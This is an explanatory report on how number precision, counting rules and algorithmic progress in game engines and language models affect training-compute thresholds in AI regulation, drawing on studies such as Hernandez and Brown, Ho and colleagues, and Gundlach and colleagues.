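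That estimate is probably too pessimistic about 4 bits. It is based on models with at most 1.7 billion parameters and on simple rounding to integers, without the measures that Nvidia later used. With a better rounding method, *QuEST* (2025) found that the best number length is about 4 bits. *Scaling Laws for Floating Point Quantization Training* (2025) found that the formula of Kumar and colleagues fits low-bit training poorly. It also found that adding training text eventually makes a model worse when the training uses a low-precision format.

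*Mixed Precision Scaling Laws for Quantized Pretraining* (2026) predicts that the best number of bits per value rises with the compute budget, and that 4 bits remain best up to larger budgets in the backward pass than in the forward pass. If so, the largest runs, which compute thresholds are meant to catch, would benefit least from 4-bit numbers.

The loss gaps that Agrusa and colleagues measured give a rough estimate of the net speed-up from current methods. In a scaling law that OpenAI researchers published in 2020, doubling the training compute lowered the loss by about 3.4%. At that rate, closing a gap of 0.8% to 1.2% takes 18% to 27% more compute, which reduces the speed-up from 2.8 to a little over 2. The loss of very large models falls more slowly, so closing the same gap would take a larger increase in compute.

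By this estimate, going from 16-bit to 4-bit numbers gives much less than a tenfold saving. Only the full series of steps from 32 bits to 4, together with the matrix units, counts as a substrate switch.

### One training run under two counting rules

President Biden's executive order set its threshold in "integer or floating-point operations", and California's law uses the same words. Neither threshold depends on how many bits each number has, so a 4-bit multiplication counts as much as a 32-bit one.

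American export controls on AI chips take number length into account. Under the rules of October 2023, a chip's score is its speed in trillions of operations per second times the length of the numbers in bits, and the main limit is 4,800. An A100 does 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so it scores 312 × 16 = 4,992. On 8-bit integers it does 624 trillion, which gives the same score. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes these controls as the most fully implemented way of enforcing AI policy through hardware.

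Nemotron 3 Ultra shows how much the choice of rule would matter for training. Multiplying six operations by its 55 billion active parameters and 20 trillion training tokens gives 6.6 × 10^24 operations, or two thirds of the European threshold, excluding the later stages of training. A weighted rule could count each 16-bit operation as one and weight the others in proportion to their number of bits, as in the compute formula of Kumar and colleagues.

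| Number format for the same run | Plain count | Count weighted by length |
|---|---|---|
| 32-bit | 6.6 × 10^24 | 1.3 × 10^25 |
| 16-bit | 6.6 × 10^24 | 6.6 × 10^24 |
| 8-bit | 6.6 × 10^24 | 3.3 × 10^24 |
| 4-bit, with 15% of operations in 16-bit | 6.6 × 10^24 | 2.4 × 10^24 |

Under the weighted rule, the model would have exceeded the 10^25 threshold if Nvidia had trained it in 32 bits, although it would hardly have been more capable. In 4 bits, Nvidia could make the run four times as large and stay below the threshold. By the rough estimate above, a 4-bit operation contributes about 80% as much to learning as a 16-bit one, but the weighted rule would count it as only 25% as much, so the plain count is the better guide to what a model can do.

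Weighting makes more sense for chips, because an exporter does not know which format the buyer will use. Without weighting, a chip's rating would also depend heavily on which format the regulator picked.

Short formats make the plain count harder to verify from outside. A cloud company can confirm the chip-hours, but a GB200 can do four times as many operations per hour in 4 bits as in 16, and a GB300 six times as many. So the regulator also has to ask which format the developer used for each part of the model. Ansari notes that the H100 already has counters for floating-point operations, but engineers built them for debugging, and they offer little protection against tampering.

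### Integers, voltages and light

The EU's AI Act counts only floating-point operations. Taken literally, it would leave out most of the work in a training run that used 8-bit integers, and researchers have already published methods for training language models that way. Lennart Heim (2024), in *(Training) Compute Thresholds*, recommended that the EU write "operations" instead, as the American order in effect did, so that the count would not depend on the type of number. This change would barely affect counts today, because nearly all training uses floating point, but the final text of the Act kept the narrower term.

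Even the broader word is meant for computers that work in separate steps. In an analogue chip, a voltage can represent an input and the conductance of a component can represent a parameter. By Ohm's law, the current through the component is their product, and currents that meet in one wire add up. Hundreds of multiplications and additions take place in a single physical event. Optical designs do something similar with light. *HEANA* (2024) proposes one for running image-recognition networks, a use that training thresholds do not cover.

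If developers train large models on analogue hardware, a regulator could still calculate the number of operations a digital chip would have needed by multiplying a model's parameters by its training tokens by six. Weighting operations by bit length would be harder, because an analogue signal has no fixed number of bits and its precision depends on electrical or optical noise. The formula would fail for a machine that learns through a physical process other than multiplying matrices, and the law would then need a new definition of an operation.

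## Chess and Go engines from supercomputers to home computers

Most improvements in chess and Go programs, unlike shorter number formats, reduced the number of operations needed to reach a given strength. This reduction is easy to measure because two programs can play each other thousands of times, and each game has a clear result.

The Elo rating is the standard measure of playing strength in chess and Go. A player's rating rises after a win and falls after a loss, and it changes more when the result is unexpected. A player rated 200 points above an opponent can expect to score about 75% of the available points, and a player rated 400 points above can expect about 91%.

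For a game program, inference means choosing moves during play. The early chess programs had almost no training cost.

### Deep Blue's 480 chips

In May 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3.5 to 2.5. Feng-hsiung Hsu, who designed much of the hardware, reports in *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips* (1999) that 30 workstation processors controlled 480 custom chess chips, which together examined about 200 million positions per second. A general-purpose computer would have needed up to 40,000 instructions for each position, or about 8 trillion per second to match that speed.

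A chess program looks ahead through the possible moves and replies, scores the final positions, and works backwards, assuming that each side plays its best move. With about 35 legal moves in a typical position, three moves by each side lead to 35^6, or 1.8 billion, positions. Alpha-beta pruning avoids most of this work. Once the program finds a reply that makes a move worse than one it has already examined, it can skip the other replies to that move. If it always tries the best move first, it needs only about 2 × 35^3, or 86,000, positions to reach the same answer.

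Another technique, quiescence search, follows captures beyond the normal depth so that the program does not stop halfway through an exchange of pieces. Hsu cites a measurement in which this helped as much as searching four half-moves deeper (a half-move is one move by one side). Searching that much deeper can require examining a thousand times as many positions, while quiescence search requires only two to four times as many.

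Deep Blue used both techniques and got the rest of its strength from hardware and from chess knowledge people built into the chips. Its programmers adjusted the scoring by hand, even between games of the match. Almost none of its computing would have counted toward a threshold on training compute, although it was the strongest chess machine in the world.

Counting the operations it used in play would not have been simple either. IBM's *Deep Blue* gives the machine's speed as 11.38 billion floating-point operations per second, about 1/700 of Hsu's figure, probably because the chess chips, which did most of the computing, did not use floating-point arithmetic.

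### From a supercomputer to a phone

In 2006 Deep Fritz, a commercial program for ordinary computers, beat the world champion Vladimir Kramnik 4 to 2. It ran on a server without chess chips. *Thirty years! Happy Birthday Fritz (6.1)* (Friedel, 2022) describes a photograph of its screen during the second game, when it was examining 9.5 million positions per second, about a twentieth of Deep Blue's speed. It had searched 18 half-moves deep in 28 seconds, or about 265 million positions at that speed. Deep Blue examined nearly 40 billion positions per move to reach a basic depth of about 12 half-moves.

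These depths are not strictly comparable, because programs differ in how many moves they skip, and Deep Fritz had only one good move in that position. The score also slightly overstates the program's strength, because Kramnik lost the second game by overlooking a checkmate in one move. Still, Hsu had suggested in 1999 that a new chess chip examining 30 million positions per second might let a desktop computer beat the champion, and Deep Fritz beat Kramnik at a third of that speed without a special chip.

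Three years later, Pocket Fritz 4 won a tournament in Buenos Aires with 9.5 points out of 10. It ran on a phone with a 528-megahertz processor, according to HIARCS's *Mercosur Cup 2009*, and examined fewer than 20,000 positions per second, or 1/10,000 of Deep Blue's rate. ChessBase's *Breakthrough performance by Pocket Fritz 4 in Buenos Aires* (2009) puts its tournament performance at 2,938 Elo.

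HIARCS, which made the program's engine, notes that this is higher than Kasparov's best rating. But the figure comes from ten games against opponents who averaged a little over 2,400, and a draw in place of one win would have lowered it by more than 100 points. The result is good evidence that the program had reached grandmaster strength, which starts at about 2,500, but weak evidence that it was any stronger.

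### New engines on old computers

The phone had a better program than the computers of 1997, but also a modern processor. Separating their effects requires running a new program on old hardware, or an old program on new hardware. The researcher Paul Christiano offered prizes for such experiments in *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?*. The title refers to the possibility that newer programs are better only because they were written for faster machines.

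Hippke had already tested this in *Measuring hardware overhang* (2020) with Stockfish 8, a free program from 2016 that does not use a neural network. He limited how many positions it could examine and estimated which old computers could have examined that many. By this estimate, the program would have reached Kasparov's level on a home computer from 1994. It needed 100 to 1,000 times less computation than the best PC programs of that time.

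A year later, Hippke's *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* repeated the experiment, using Stockfish's measured speed on old computers instead of general speed ratings. These are some of the results:

| Positions examined per move | Elo rating of Stockfish 8 |
|---|---|
| 17.5 million | 3,302 |
| 1.1 million | 3,205 |
| 137,000 | 2,977 |
| 68,000 | 2,802 |
| 17,000 | 2,439 |
| 4,300 | 1,903 |

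Hippke concluded that Stockfish 8 would have reached Kasparov's level on a 1997 PC, while the PC programs of the period reached it only around 2006. His own measurements suggest a date slightly earlier than 1997. A 75-megahertz Pentium from 1995 examined 6,200 positions per second, or about 140,000 in the 22.5 seconds per move on which he based the ratings. According to the table, that is enough for a rating of nearly 3,000 points.

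Stockfish 8 would need to examine roughly 80,000 positions per move to play at Kasparov's level in the match, about 2,850. That is 1/500,000 as many as Deep Blue examined. The ratings come from games between programs and may not match human ratings exactly. But even if they are 200 points too high, Deep Blue examined more than 100,000 times as many positions as Stockfish 8 would have needed.

The table also shows why a compute-equivalent gain depends on scale. At the top of the range, an improvement worth about 100 points cuts the computation needed by a factor of 16. At the bottom, where doubling the computation adds more than 300 points, the same improvement cuts it by only about 20%.

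### Old engines on new computers

The reverse experiment is harder because a very old program loses every game, so the results don't show how much weaker it is. When Hippke ran Rebel 6, a leading program of the 1990s, against a current version of Stockfish on the same modern computer, Rebel lost all 1,000 games.

Hippke's *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* compares Stockfish 3, from 2013, with Stockfish 13, from 2021. Stockfish 3 needed about 32 times as much computation to play equally well. Over the same eight years, processors costing less than $1,000 became about eight times as fast at running Stockfish, so software contributed five doublings and hardware three.

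The split between hardware and software is less certain when measured in rating points. Running Stockfish 3 on hardware eight times as fast gained it 189 points. The total gap between the versions is 379 points on an independent rating list but 631 in the Stockfish team's own tests, so hardware explains between 30% and 50% of the progress. Hippke tested only fast games, of 30 seconds or less. The factor of 32 is more useful for comparing costs because it does not depend on which rating gap is right.

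Several software changes made this possible. Alpha-beta pruning skips only moves that cannot affect the result of the search. Newer programs also skip moves that look bad, or search them less deeply, so they sometimes miss a good one. Programmers also improved how programs score positions, testing each change in thousands of fast games. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* describes fairly regular progress over the decades, which fits many small improvements better than one great invention.

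Since 2020, Stockfish has scored positions with a small neural network. The network's inputs record which piece stands on which square, and a move changes only a few of them. The program can therefore update the sums in the first and largest layer instead of recalculating them. The remaining layers are tiny and use short integers, so the network runs quickly on an ordinary processor. Stockfish's developers also had to spend computation on training the network to predict the scores that a deeper search would give.

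### AlphaGo's shrinking hardware

Go was harder for computers because a player can choose among up to 361 points and nobody had found a simple way to score a position. AlphaGo, from the company DeepMind, used one neural network to suggest moves and another to estimate who was winning. A tree search then explored the most promising moves. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, compare four versions, each given five seconds per move:

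| Version | Known for | Hardware in play | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan | Beating the European champion, October 2015 | 176 graphics chips | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Lee | Beating Lee Sedol, March 2016 | 48 TPUs | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Master | Winning 60 online games against top professionals, January 2017 | 4 TPUs | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Zero | Learning without human games, October 2017 | 4 TPUs | 5,185 |

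The first reduction came largely from hardware, as DeepMind replaced graphics chips with Google's TPUs. A chart in Silver and Hassabis's *AlphaGo Zero* (2017) shows the chips' rated power falling from over 40,000 watts to about 10,000. The next reduction, from 48 TPUs to 4, came mainly from algorithms. The chip count could overstate the reduction in computation if the later chips were faster, but Okun reported from a Go conference in China that David Silver of DeepMind said the 2017 version used a tenth of AlphaGo Lee's computation.

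The new design merged the two networks into one and gave it a better architecture. Silver and colleagues found that each change added about 600 points. AlphaGo Zero also no longer judged a position by playing fast, random games to the end, and relied on the network's estimate instead.

Training still took a lot of computation. AlphaGo Zero learned by playing against itself, starting with random moves. For each move, the search evaluated about 1,600 positions and usually found a better move than the network's first suggestion. The training program then adjusted the network to predict the search's choice and the winner of the game. In three days it played 4.9 million games, and it then beat AlphaGo Lee 100 games to 0. The version in the table trained for 40 days and played 29 million games.

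Nearly all of the computation in this training was inference. Assuming 200 moves per game, the three-day run evaluated about 1.6 trillion positions while playing (4.9 million games × 200 moves × 1,600 positions per move). The learning processed 1.4 billion positions, each of which took about three times as much computation as an evaluation. The games therefore took several hundred times as much computation as the learning, and a count that left them out would have missed more than 99% of the total.

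### KataGo's 50-fold saving in training

Facebook repeated DeepMind's method in ELF OpenGo and published the result. Training took about two weeks on 2,000 Nvidia V100 graphics chips, or 74 chip-years. Wu (2019), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, trained a stronger program, KataGo, in 19 days on about 27 chips of the same type. That is 1.4 chip-years, or about one-fiftieth as much. A separate comparison, based on the number and size of network evaluations, gave a similar factor. KataGo's training was also about ten times as efficient as that of Leela Zero, a public project that had trained its program for several years.

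The computation needed to play stayed about the same. KataGo's final network was as large as ELF's, and with equal thinking time on one graphics chip, KataGo scored 62% to 64% against ELF.

Wu measured the effect of each main improvement by leaving it out of two-day training runs. Each factor is how many times longer training took to reach the same strength without that improvement.

| Improvement | How it helps | Factor |
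|---|---|---|
| Varying the search | A quarter of the moves get a long search and the rest a short one, so more games finish | 1.37 |
| Forced exploration | The search must try some unusual moves, but the network does not learn to imitate the bad ones | 1.25 |
| Global pooling | Every part of the network can use information from the whole board | 1.60 |
| Predicting the opponent's reply | The network learns more from each position | 1.30 |
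| Predicting the score and who owns each point | The network learns where on the board the game was won | 1.65 |
| Go-specific inputs and rules | The network does not have to discover some basic tactics | 1.55 |

Predicting ownership helps because a game's result contains very little information. Training the network on who ended up with each of the board's 361 points shows where its predictions were wrong, which it would otherwise have to infer from wins and losses alone.

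The product of the six factors is 9.1, well short of 50. Wu thinks the short tests understate the gains, since several of the techniques were still becoming more useful when the tests ended. Differences in software and hardware probably explain some of the rest. KataGo also started with a small network that needed less compute and moved to larger ones as it improved, and the tests did not measure the effect of this separately.

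At the V100's top speed of 125 trillion operations per second, KataGo's training could have used at most 5.5 × 10^21 operations and ELF's at most 2.9 × 10^23. Both figures are far below the European threshold. A threshold of 10^22 for Go programs would probably have covered ELF but not KataGo, although KataGo was slightly stronger.

KataGo's developers soon used their more efficient training method to build a much stronger player, which took far more compute. KataGo passed ELF after 513 chip-days, but its later networks took the equivalent of more than 15,000, according to *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022).

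### One training run, many levels of strength

Self-play training for chess has since also become cheap enough for one person. In *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess*, Braun (2026) trained a network with 6.3 million parameters, starting from random play, in two and a half days on a single machine with eight graphics chips. He then tested the finished network with different amounts of search against versions of Stockfish 13 with known ratings.

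| Positions searched per move | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| None (the network's first choice) | 1,658 |
| 100 | 2,456 |
| 1,000 | 2,925 |
| 10,000 | 3,114 |
| 100,000 | 3,251 |

The network plays like an amateur without search, but its rating is far above any human's with 100,000 searches, which take less than five seconds. Under a threshold on training compute, all five players would count as the same model.

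### What carries over from games

Chess and Go have fixed rules and a clear winner, so a program can produce as much reliable training data as its owner will pay for. Most language tasks have neither. For example, no rule decides which of two legal opinions is better, and a model that trains on its own unchecked answers can learn its own mistakes. Mathematics and programming are the closest to games, because a computer can often check the answer. Researchers have also measured large efficiency gains in language and image models, but mostly from different methods.

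A method that works for one game may not work for another. Braun tried KataGo's mixture of long and short searches in chess and dropped it. The short searches took 43% of the planned search effort but did not teach the network which moves to choose. They are worthwhile in Go because games are long and each finished game is valuable. Chess games are shorter, and Braun's network was already learning to predict their results.

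Elo ratings can also hide specific weaknesses, because they average over many opponents. In 1984 the chess master David Levy, who had studied the typical weaknesses of computers, beat the supercomputer program Cray Blitz 4 games to 0, although Hsu considers the two about equally strong. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* describes a modern version of this approach that used programs trained specifically to defeat KataGo.

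## The transformer and other algorithmic gains in training

Better training methods have also cut the number of operations needed to train image and language models. For image models, researchers measured the reduction directly by training old and new networks to the same accuracy. For language models, the best-known figure, a reduction of about 22,000-fold over nine years, comes instead from a statistical fit to published results. Later experiments suggest that most of this reduction appears only in large training runs.

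### A gain that depends on scale

If an old method needs C operations to reach some result and a new method needs C / f(C), then f(C) is the new method's compute-equivalent gain. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) write the gain as a function of C because it may differ between small and large training runs.

For example, suppose a method can match the result of a run of 10^18 operations with half the compute, and that of a run of 10^24 with a tenth. Then f(10^18) = 2 and f(10^24) = 10. Someone who had tested the method only against the smaller run would expect it to need 5 × 10^23 operations to match the larger one, when 10^23 are enough.

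### 44 times less compute for AlexNet's accuracy

AlexNet, an image-classification network from 2012, took roughly 5 × 10^17 operations to train. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, counted how many operations later networks needed to do as well. They used public code to train about a dozen designs on ImageNet and noted when each one reached 79.1% accuracy, the level of their own copy of AlexNet. An answer counted as right if the correct category was among the network's five best guesses. For EfficientNet, the most efficient design, they got the training figures from its developers.

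The total is the number of passes through the photographs times the operations per pass, so a network can save on either.

| Network | Year | Reduction in passes | Reduction in operations per pass | Total reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 2012 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| GoogLeNet | 2014 | 11 | 0.38 | 4.3 |
| MobileNet | 2017 | 8.2 | 1.35 | 11 |
| ShuffleNet v2 | 2018 | 4.5 | 5.5 | 25 |
| EfficientNet | 2019 | 22 | 2.0 | 44 |

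GoogLeNet, for instance, used 2.6 times as many operations per pass as AlexNet but needed only an eleventh as many passes. Hernandez and Brown credit several ideas for the overall gain. Sparser connections between layers leave out multiplications that contribute little. Batch normalization rescales values inside the network during training so that the network learns in fewer steps. Residual connections carry values around a layer as well as through it. Shrinking ResNet-50, a larger network, to suit AlexNet's accuracy also cut the compute needed by a factor of 2.1.

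With a 44-fold reduction in compute, a network as good as AlexNet can be trained with about 10^16 operations, the level of the imaginary 2011 threshold. AlexNet itself took about 50 times as many.

The exact factor depends on details of the experiment. AlexNet reached 78.8% after 62 of its 90 training passes and gained 0.3 percentage points in the other 28. If training had stopped at 62 passes, the measured reduction in compute would have been 30-fold instead of 44-fold. Hernandez and Brown also smoothed the schedule for shrinking the training program's corrections, which often made the measured reduction two to four times larger.

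The choice of accuracy level can matter even more. Erdil and Besiroglu's *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) finds that the compute needed for 60% accuracy on the first guess halves every 7.7 months, while the compute needed for 88% halves in less than a month. Hernandez and Brown consider their own figure an underestimate because it starts with AlexNet and so leaves out the earlier progress that made AlexNet's accuracy feasible.

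### An estimate of 22,000 for language models

Scaling up a language model from 2014 until it matches a modern one would cost far too much. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, therefore worked from published results. They collected more than 400 models that researchers had tested on the same Wikipedia articles and news text. For about 231 of these they knew the score, the date, the number of parameters and the amount of training text. They then fitted a formula to the data:

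loss = floor + A / (effective parameters)^α + B / (effective tokens)^β

The floor is the error that even a perfect model would make, because nobody can predict the next word of a text with certainty. The other two terms shrink as the model gets larger and is trained on more text. The effective number of parameters or tokens is the actual number multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with the year of publication. Compute is proportional to parameters times tokens. If better methods double the factor for parameters every 24 months and the factor for tokens every 12, effective compute doubles every 8 months, because 1/24 + 1/12 = 1/8.

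By one estimate, algorithmic gains halved the compute needed to reach a given loss every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. Extending this kind of trend from 2014 to 2023 gives a gain of about 22,000-fold. Physical compute grew roughly a millionfold over the same period, so it contributed more than algorithms did.

Ho and colleagues warn against relying on the figure of 22,000. No comparison in their data shows a gain of even 10,000. The formula also assumes that the gain depends only on the year, so the methods of 2023 would help a tiny model as much as a huge one. Ho and colleagues tried alternatives in which the exponents α and β vary, and these fitted the data almost equally well, so published results could not settle whether the gain depends on scale. A later study, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), could not test the question either, because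 its data covered too narrow a range of compute.

### Testing the innovations directly

In experiments on a language model with 3.6 million parameters, Gundlach and colleagues replaced one modern component at a time with an older alternative and measured how much more training compute the model needed to reach a loss of 5.3. That loss corresponds to the uncertainty in predicting the next token when about 200 tokens are equally likely, since e^5.3 is about 200.

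| Modern component | What it does | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Normalization before each layer instead of after it | Keeps the values entering a layer in a steady range | 1.87 |
| AdamW optimizer | Adapts the size of the correction to each parameter | 1.67 |
| Rotary position encoding | Tells the model how far apart two tokens are | 1.44 |
| SwiGLU activation | Uses a more flexible formula for a neuron's output | 1.17 |
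| Cosine learning-rate schedule | Shrinks the corrections gradually over the run | Under 1.05 |

These gains do not simply multiply. The researchers built a "retro" version of the model in which four components followed the practice of around 2017. Multiplying the gains from the separate tests suggested that the modern version would be 3.55 times as efficient as the retro one, but it was only 1.33 times as efficient. An old component probably reduces efficiency more in a model whose other parts are new than in one with the parts it was designed for.

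The total gain from an LSTM, the main type of language model before 2017, to the modern model was 7.9-fold when the two were compared directly. Multiplying the separate estimates would have given 21.7. The researchers could not test some other improvements well at this size, but published estimates give a factor of 2 for mixture-of-experts designs, up to 3 for better data and about 1.6 for better ways of splitting text into tokens. Multiplying 7.9 by these factors gives up to about 76, and the estimate of 22,000 is about 290 times that.

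### From LSTM to transformer

A long short-term memory (LSTM) network processes text one token at a time and keeps a running memory of fixed size. It cannot begin its calculation for one token until it has finished the previous one.

The transformer, which Google researchers introduced in 2017, replaces this running memory with a step called attention, which compares each token with every earlier token and takes information from the ones that seem relevant. During training, the whole text is available from the start, so a chip can make these comparisons for all the tokens at once. But the number of comparisons grows with the square of the text's length, and a passage of 1,000 tokens needs about half a million.

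The transformer processes many tokens at once, which suits graphics chips, so it lowered the price per operation as well as the number of operations needed. The compute-equivalent gain measures only the reduction in operations.

Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs with up to 20.5 million parameters and transformers with up to 29 million on the same web text, tuning the learning rate for each type and size. To reach a loss of 5.3, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the modern transformer. At a loss of about 4.4, equivalent to choosing among 81 equally likely tokens, the LSTM needed 29 times as much. The researchers extended both trends to the typical training compute of 2017 and got a factor of about 77.

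Translation results from the period show similar gains. In *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) estimate a 20- to 50-fold gain in compute efficiency from the experiments in the original transformer paper. In one of these, a transformer trained with 3.3 × 10^18 operations translated English into German at least as well as an older system trained with 7.7 × 10^19. Hernandez and Brown found that the transformer needed 61 times less training compute than a translation system from 2014 to perform as well.

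Ho and colleagues estimate from a statistical fit that the transformer brought a 7.2-fold gain, with a range of 3.3 to 45.7. Gundlach and colleagues cite a figure of 60-fold from the same study, but this appears to be Hernandez and Brown's result for translation, which Ho and colleagues quote for comparison.

### How two power laws move apart

In both kinds of network, the loss above the floor falls as a power of training compute. Gundlach and colleagues estimate the floor at 1.9 and fit these two curves, here using the transformer with 2017-style components:

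LSTM: loss above floor = 39.7 × C^(−0.067)

transformer: loss above floor = 74.9 × C^(−0.089)

The small difference between the exponents has a large effect on the compute required. To halve the loss above the floor, a developer must multiply an LSTM's compute by 2^(1/0.067), or about 31,000, and a transformer's by 2^(1/0.089), or about 2,400. Each halving therefore increases the ratio of LSTM compute to transformer compute by a factor of about 13.

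To find the gain at a particular point, take a transformer trained with 10^18 operations. Its loss above the floor is 74.9 × (10^18)^(−0.089) = 1.87. For the LSTM to reach 1.87, C must be (39.7 / 1.87)^(1/0.067), or about 6 × 10^19. The gain is 6 × 10^19 / 10^18, or about 60. The same calculation at other sizes gives:

| Transformer's compute | Loss above floor | LSTM's compute for the same loss | Gain |
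|---|---|---|---|
| 10^16 | 2.82 | 1.4 × 10^17 | 14 |
| 10^18 | 1.87 | 6.2 × 10^19 | 62 |
| 10^20 | 1.24 | 2.8 × 10^22 | 280 |
| 10^22 | 0.83 | 1.3 × 10^25 | 1,300 |

Nobody improves either method between the first row and the last. The gain grows from 14 to 1,300 only because the runs get larger.

By contrast, the curves for the retro and modern transformers are nearly parallel, with exponents of 0.089 and 0.093. Gundlach and colleagues treat this difference as negligible and assume the later components provide a fixed gain at every scale.

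### The Chinchilla rebalancing

The other gain that grows with scale came from dividing the same compute differently. A fixed amount of compute can train a large model on little text or a smaller one on more. In 2020, researchers at OpenAI led by Jared Kaplan advised putting most of any increase in compute into model size. For ten times the compute, they recommended a model 5.5 times as large, trained on 1.8 times as much text.

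In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) trained more than 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters. They concluded instead that model size and the amount of training text should grow equally, each by a factor of about 3.2 when compute grows tenfold. To test this, they trained a model called Chinchilla with about the same compute as Gopher, DeepMind's existing model. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, compared with 280 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens for Gopher. It scored 67.5% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, more than 7 percentage points above Gopher. It also needed much less compute to run because it was a quarter of the size.

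Kaplan's group went wrong partly because it used the same learning-rate schedule for every run. The schedule did not suit shorter runs, so training on less text looked worse than it was. Many of its models also had fewer than 100 million parameters, too few to show how the best balance changes at larger sizes. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024) lists later studies that confirmed the equal split, although one found that high-quality text shifts the balance somewhat towards larger models.

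Near the scale of Kaplan's experiments, the two rules give almost the same result. By Gundlach and colleagues' formula, the new rule cuts the compute needed by a factor of only 1.2 at 10^20 operations, but by 3.7 at 1.3 × 10^22. Ho and colleagues calculate a factor of 2 to 4 for the largest models of their time.

Gundlach and colleagues combine all the gains for a model trained with 1.3 × 10^22 operations, which they take as typical for a notable model in 2023. Switching from an LSTM to a transformer trained by Kaplan's rule accounts for a factor of 352, switching to Chinchilla's rule for 3.7, and everything else they include for 2.6, which multiply to about 3,360. Because the factors multiply, the researchers measure each one's share by its logarithm, and the first two account for 88% of the total (log 1,300 / log 3,360). The total is still 6.5 times smaller than the estimate of 22,000.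 They suggest that better data, better tokenizers and many small innovations could explain the rest.

### Possible bias in the statistical fit

Ho and colleagues' formula assumes that all developers in a given year have equally good methods. Whitfill (2025) points out in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* that this is unrealistic and could distort the result. If the developers with the best methods also use the most data, the fit underestimates algorithmic progress because it counts some of the methods' benefit as a benefit of data. If good methods let developers use less data, the fit overestimates progress.

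In Whitfill's simulations, a true rate of progress of 45% a year could be estimated as 16.5% or 93%, depending on which of these tendencies was present. The data suggest that the historical estimate is too high. Controlled experiments put the exponent β, which describes the benefit of more text, at about 0.37, while the historical fit gives about 0.04. Since the estimated rate is inversely proportional to β, it could be nine times too high.

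The total gain would then be the ninth root of 22,000, which is only about 3. This is hard to reconcile with the experiments, since Gundlach and colleagues already found a total gain of 7.9 for tiny models. Whitfill calls the estimate a first pass, and Ho and colleagues attribute the low β to the size of the models in their data. Even so, Anson Ho calls the objection "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal" in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*.

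### Extrapolation from very small models

Ho mainly objects that the competing study extrapolates too far. The largest LSTM runs used roughly 10^17 operations, and the comparison for 2023 is at 1.3 × 10^22, about 100,000 times more. Only the first row of the table above is close to the scale of anything the researchers trained, since their final experiments took three days on eight graphics chips.

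Small errors in the exponents can therefore greatly change the estimated total gain. When Gundlach and colleagues changed the difference between the two exponents by 25% in either direction, keeping the curves fixed at 10^16 operations, the total gain ranged from 485 to 35,860. The transformer and Chinchilla still accounted for most of it, so the conclusion that a few scale-dependent changes dominate is better supported than any particular total.

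The results of Gundlach and colleagues may not hold for larger models, because Kaplan's mistake also came from extrapolating small experiments, and their models were smaller than many of his. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites a survey of the field that found scaling laws hard to reproduce, and unreliable when they were built from small models.

The choice of LSTM also matters. Gundlach and colleagues followed a 2017 recipe in which the training program traced errors back through only 32 tokens at a time, while the transformer could learn from 128. This may have held the LSTM back more as the models grew. But even 128 tokens is very short, and transformers probably have a greater advantage on long texts. The researchers also acknowledge that large LSTMs may have better settings, which few people have looked for. *xLSTM Scaling Laws* (2025) reports that a modern descendant of the LSTM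 reaches a lower loss than a transformer for the same compute. The growing gap is therefore between the transformer and the LSTMs of its time, and may not apply to every network that reads text in order.

### Progress compared with what?

If an algorithmic gain grows with scale, the measured rate of progress depends on which algorithm is used as the baseline. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* gives the example of developers who switch from LSTMs to transformers in 2018 and then change only the amount of compute. If the transformer's advantage is ten times greater at the scale of 2025 than at that of 2018, a comparison with LSTMs shows a further tenfold algorithmic gain over those seven years, even though the algorithms have not changed since the switch.

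Gundlach and colleagues calculate how large the effect could be for a series of increasingly large mixture-of-experts models. The models' efficiency rises by about 63% a year relative to LSTMs, but stays at a factor of 2 relative to ordinary transformers. This effect could explain much of the trend that Ho and colleagues found, because newer models in their data tended to use more compute.

Patel and Han's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026) tests more recent progress directly by training models with different combinations of public designs and text collections from 2019 to 2025, using up to 10^19 operations per run. It compares their scores on ten fairly easy tests, most of them multiple-choice. Newer designs gave a gain of 3.7, and newer text collections gave a gain of 12.

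All of these designs were transformers, so the modest gain of 3.7 fits the finding that later changes to the architecture add little at small scale. The gain of 12 from data is much larger than the factor of 3 that Gundlach and colleagues considered, although the two studies used different tests. Patel and Han caution that some design changes may matter only in larger runs. They also think that carefully selecting text may help large models less, because these have the capacity to learn from worse text too.

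### From small tests to thresholds of 10^25

By the extrapolation in the last row of the power-law table, a transformer trained with 10^22 operations, a thousandth of the European threshold, would reach the same loss as an LSTM trained with 1.3 × 10^25, which is above the threshold. At 70 cents per 10^18 operations, the price of reaching that loss would fall from $9 million to $7,000.

A regulator who had measured a 7.9-fold gain in small runs would have expected the transformer to need 1.6 × 10^24 operations. A threshold lowered to that figure would still have been about 160 times too high to cover the model.

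Small tests can also err in the other direction. *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, from Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, cites evidence that filtering training data helps small models but can harm very large ones. A regulator who relied on small runs would then lower the threshold too far. In Sanderson and colleagues' experiments, the methods they expected to help at scale made small models worse, so a small test could miss an important innovation.

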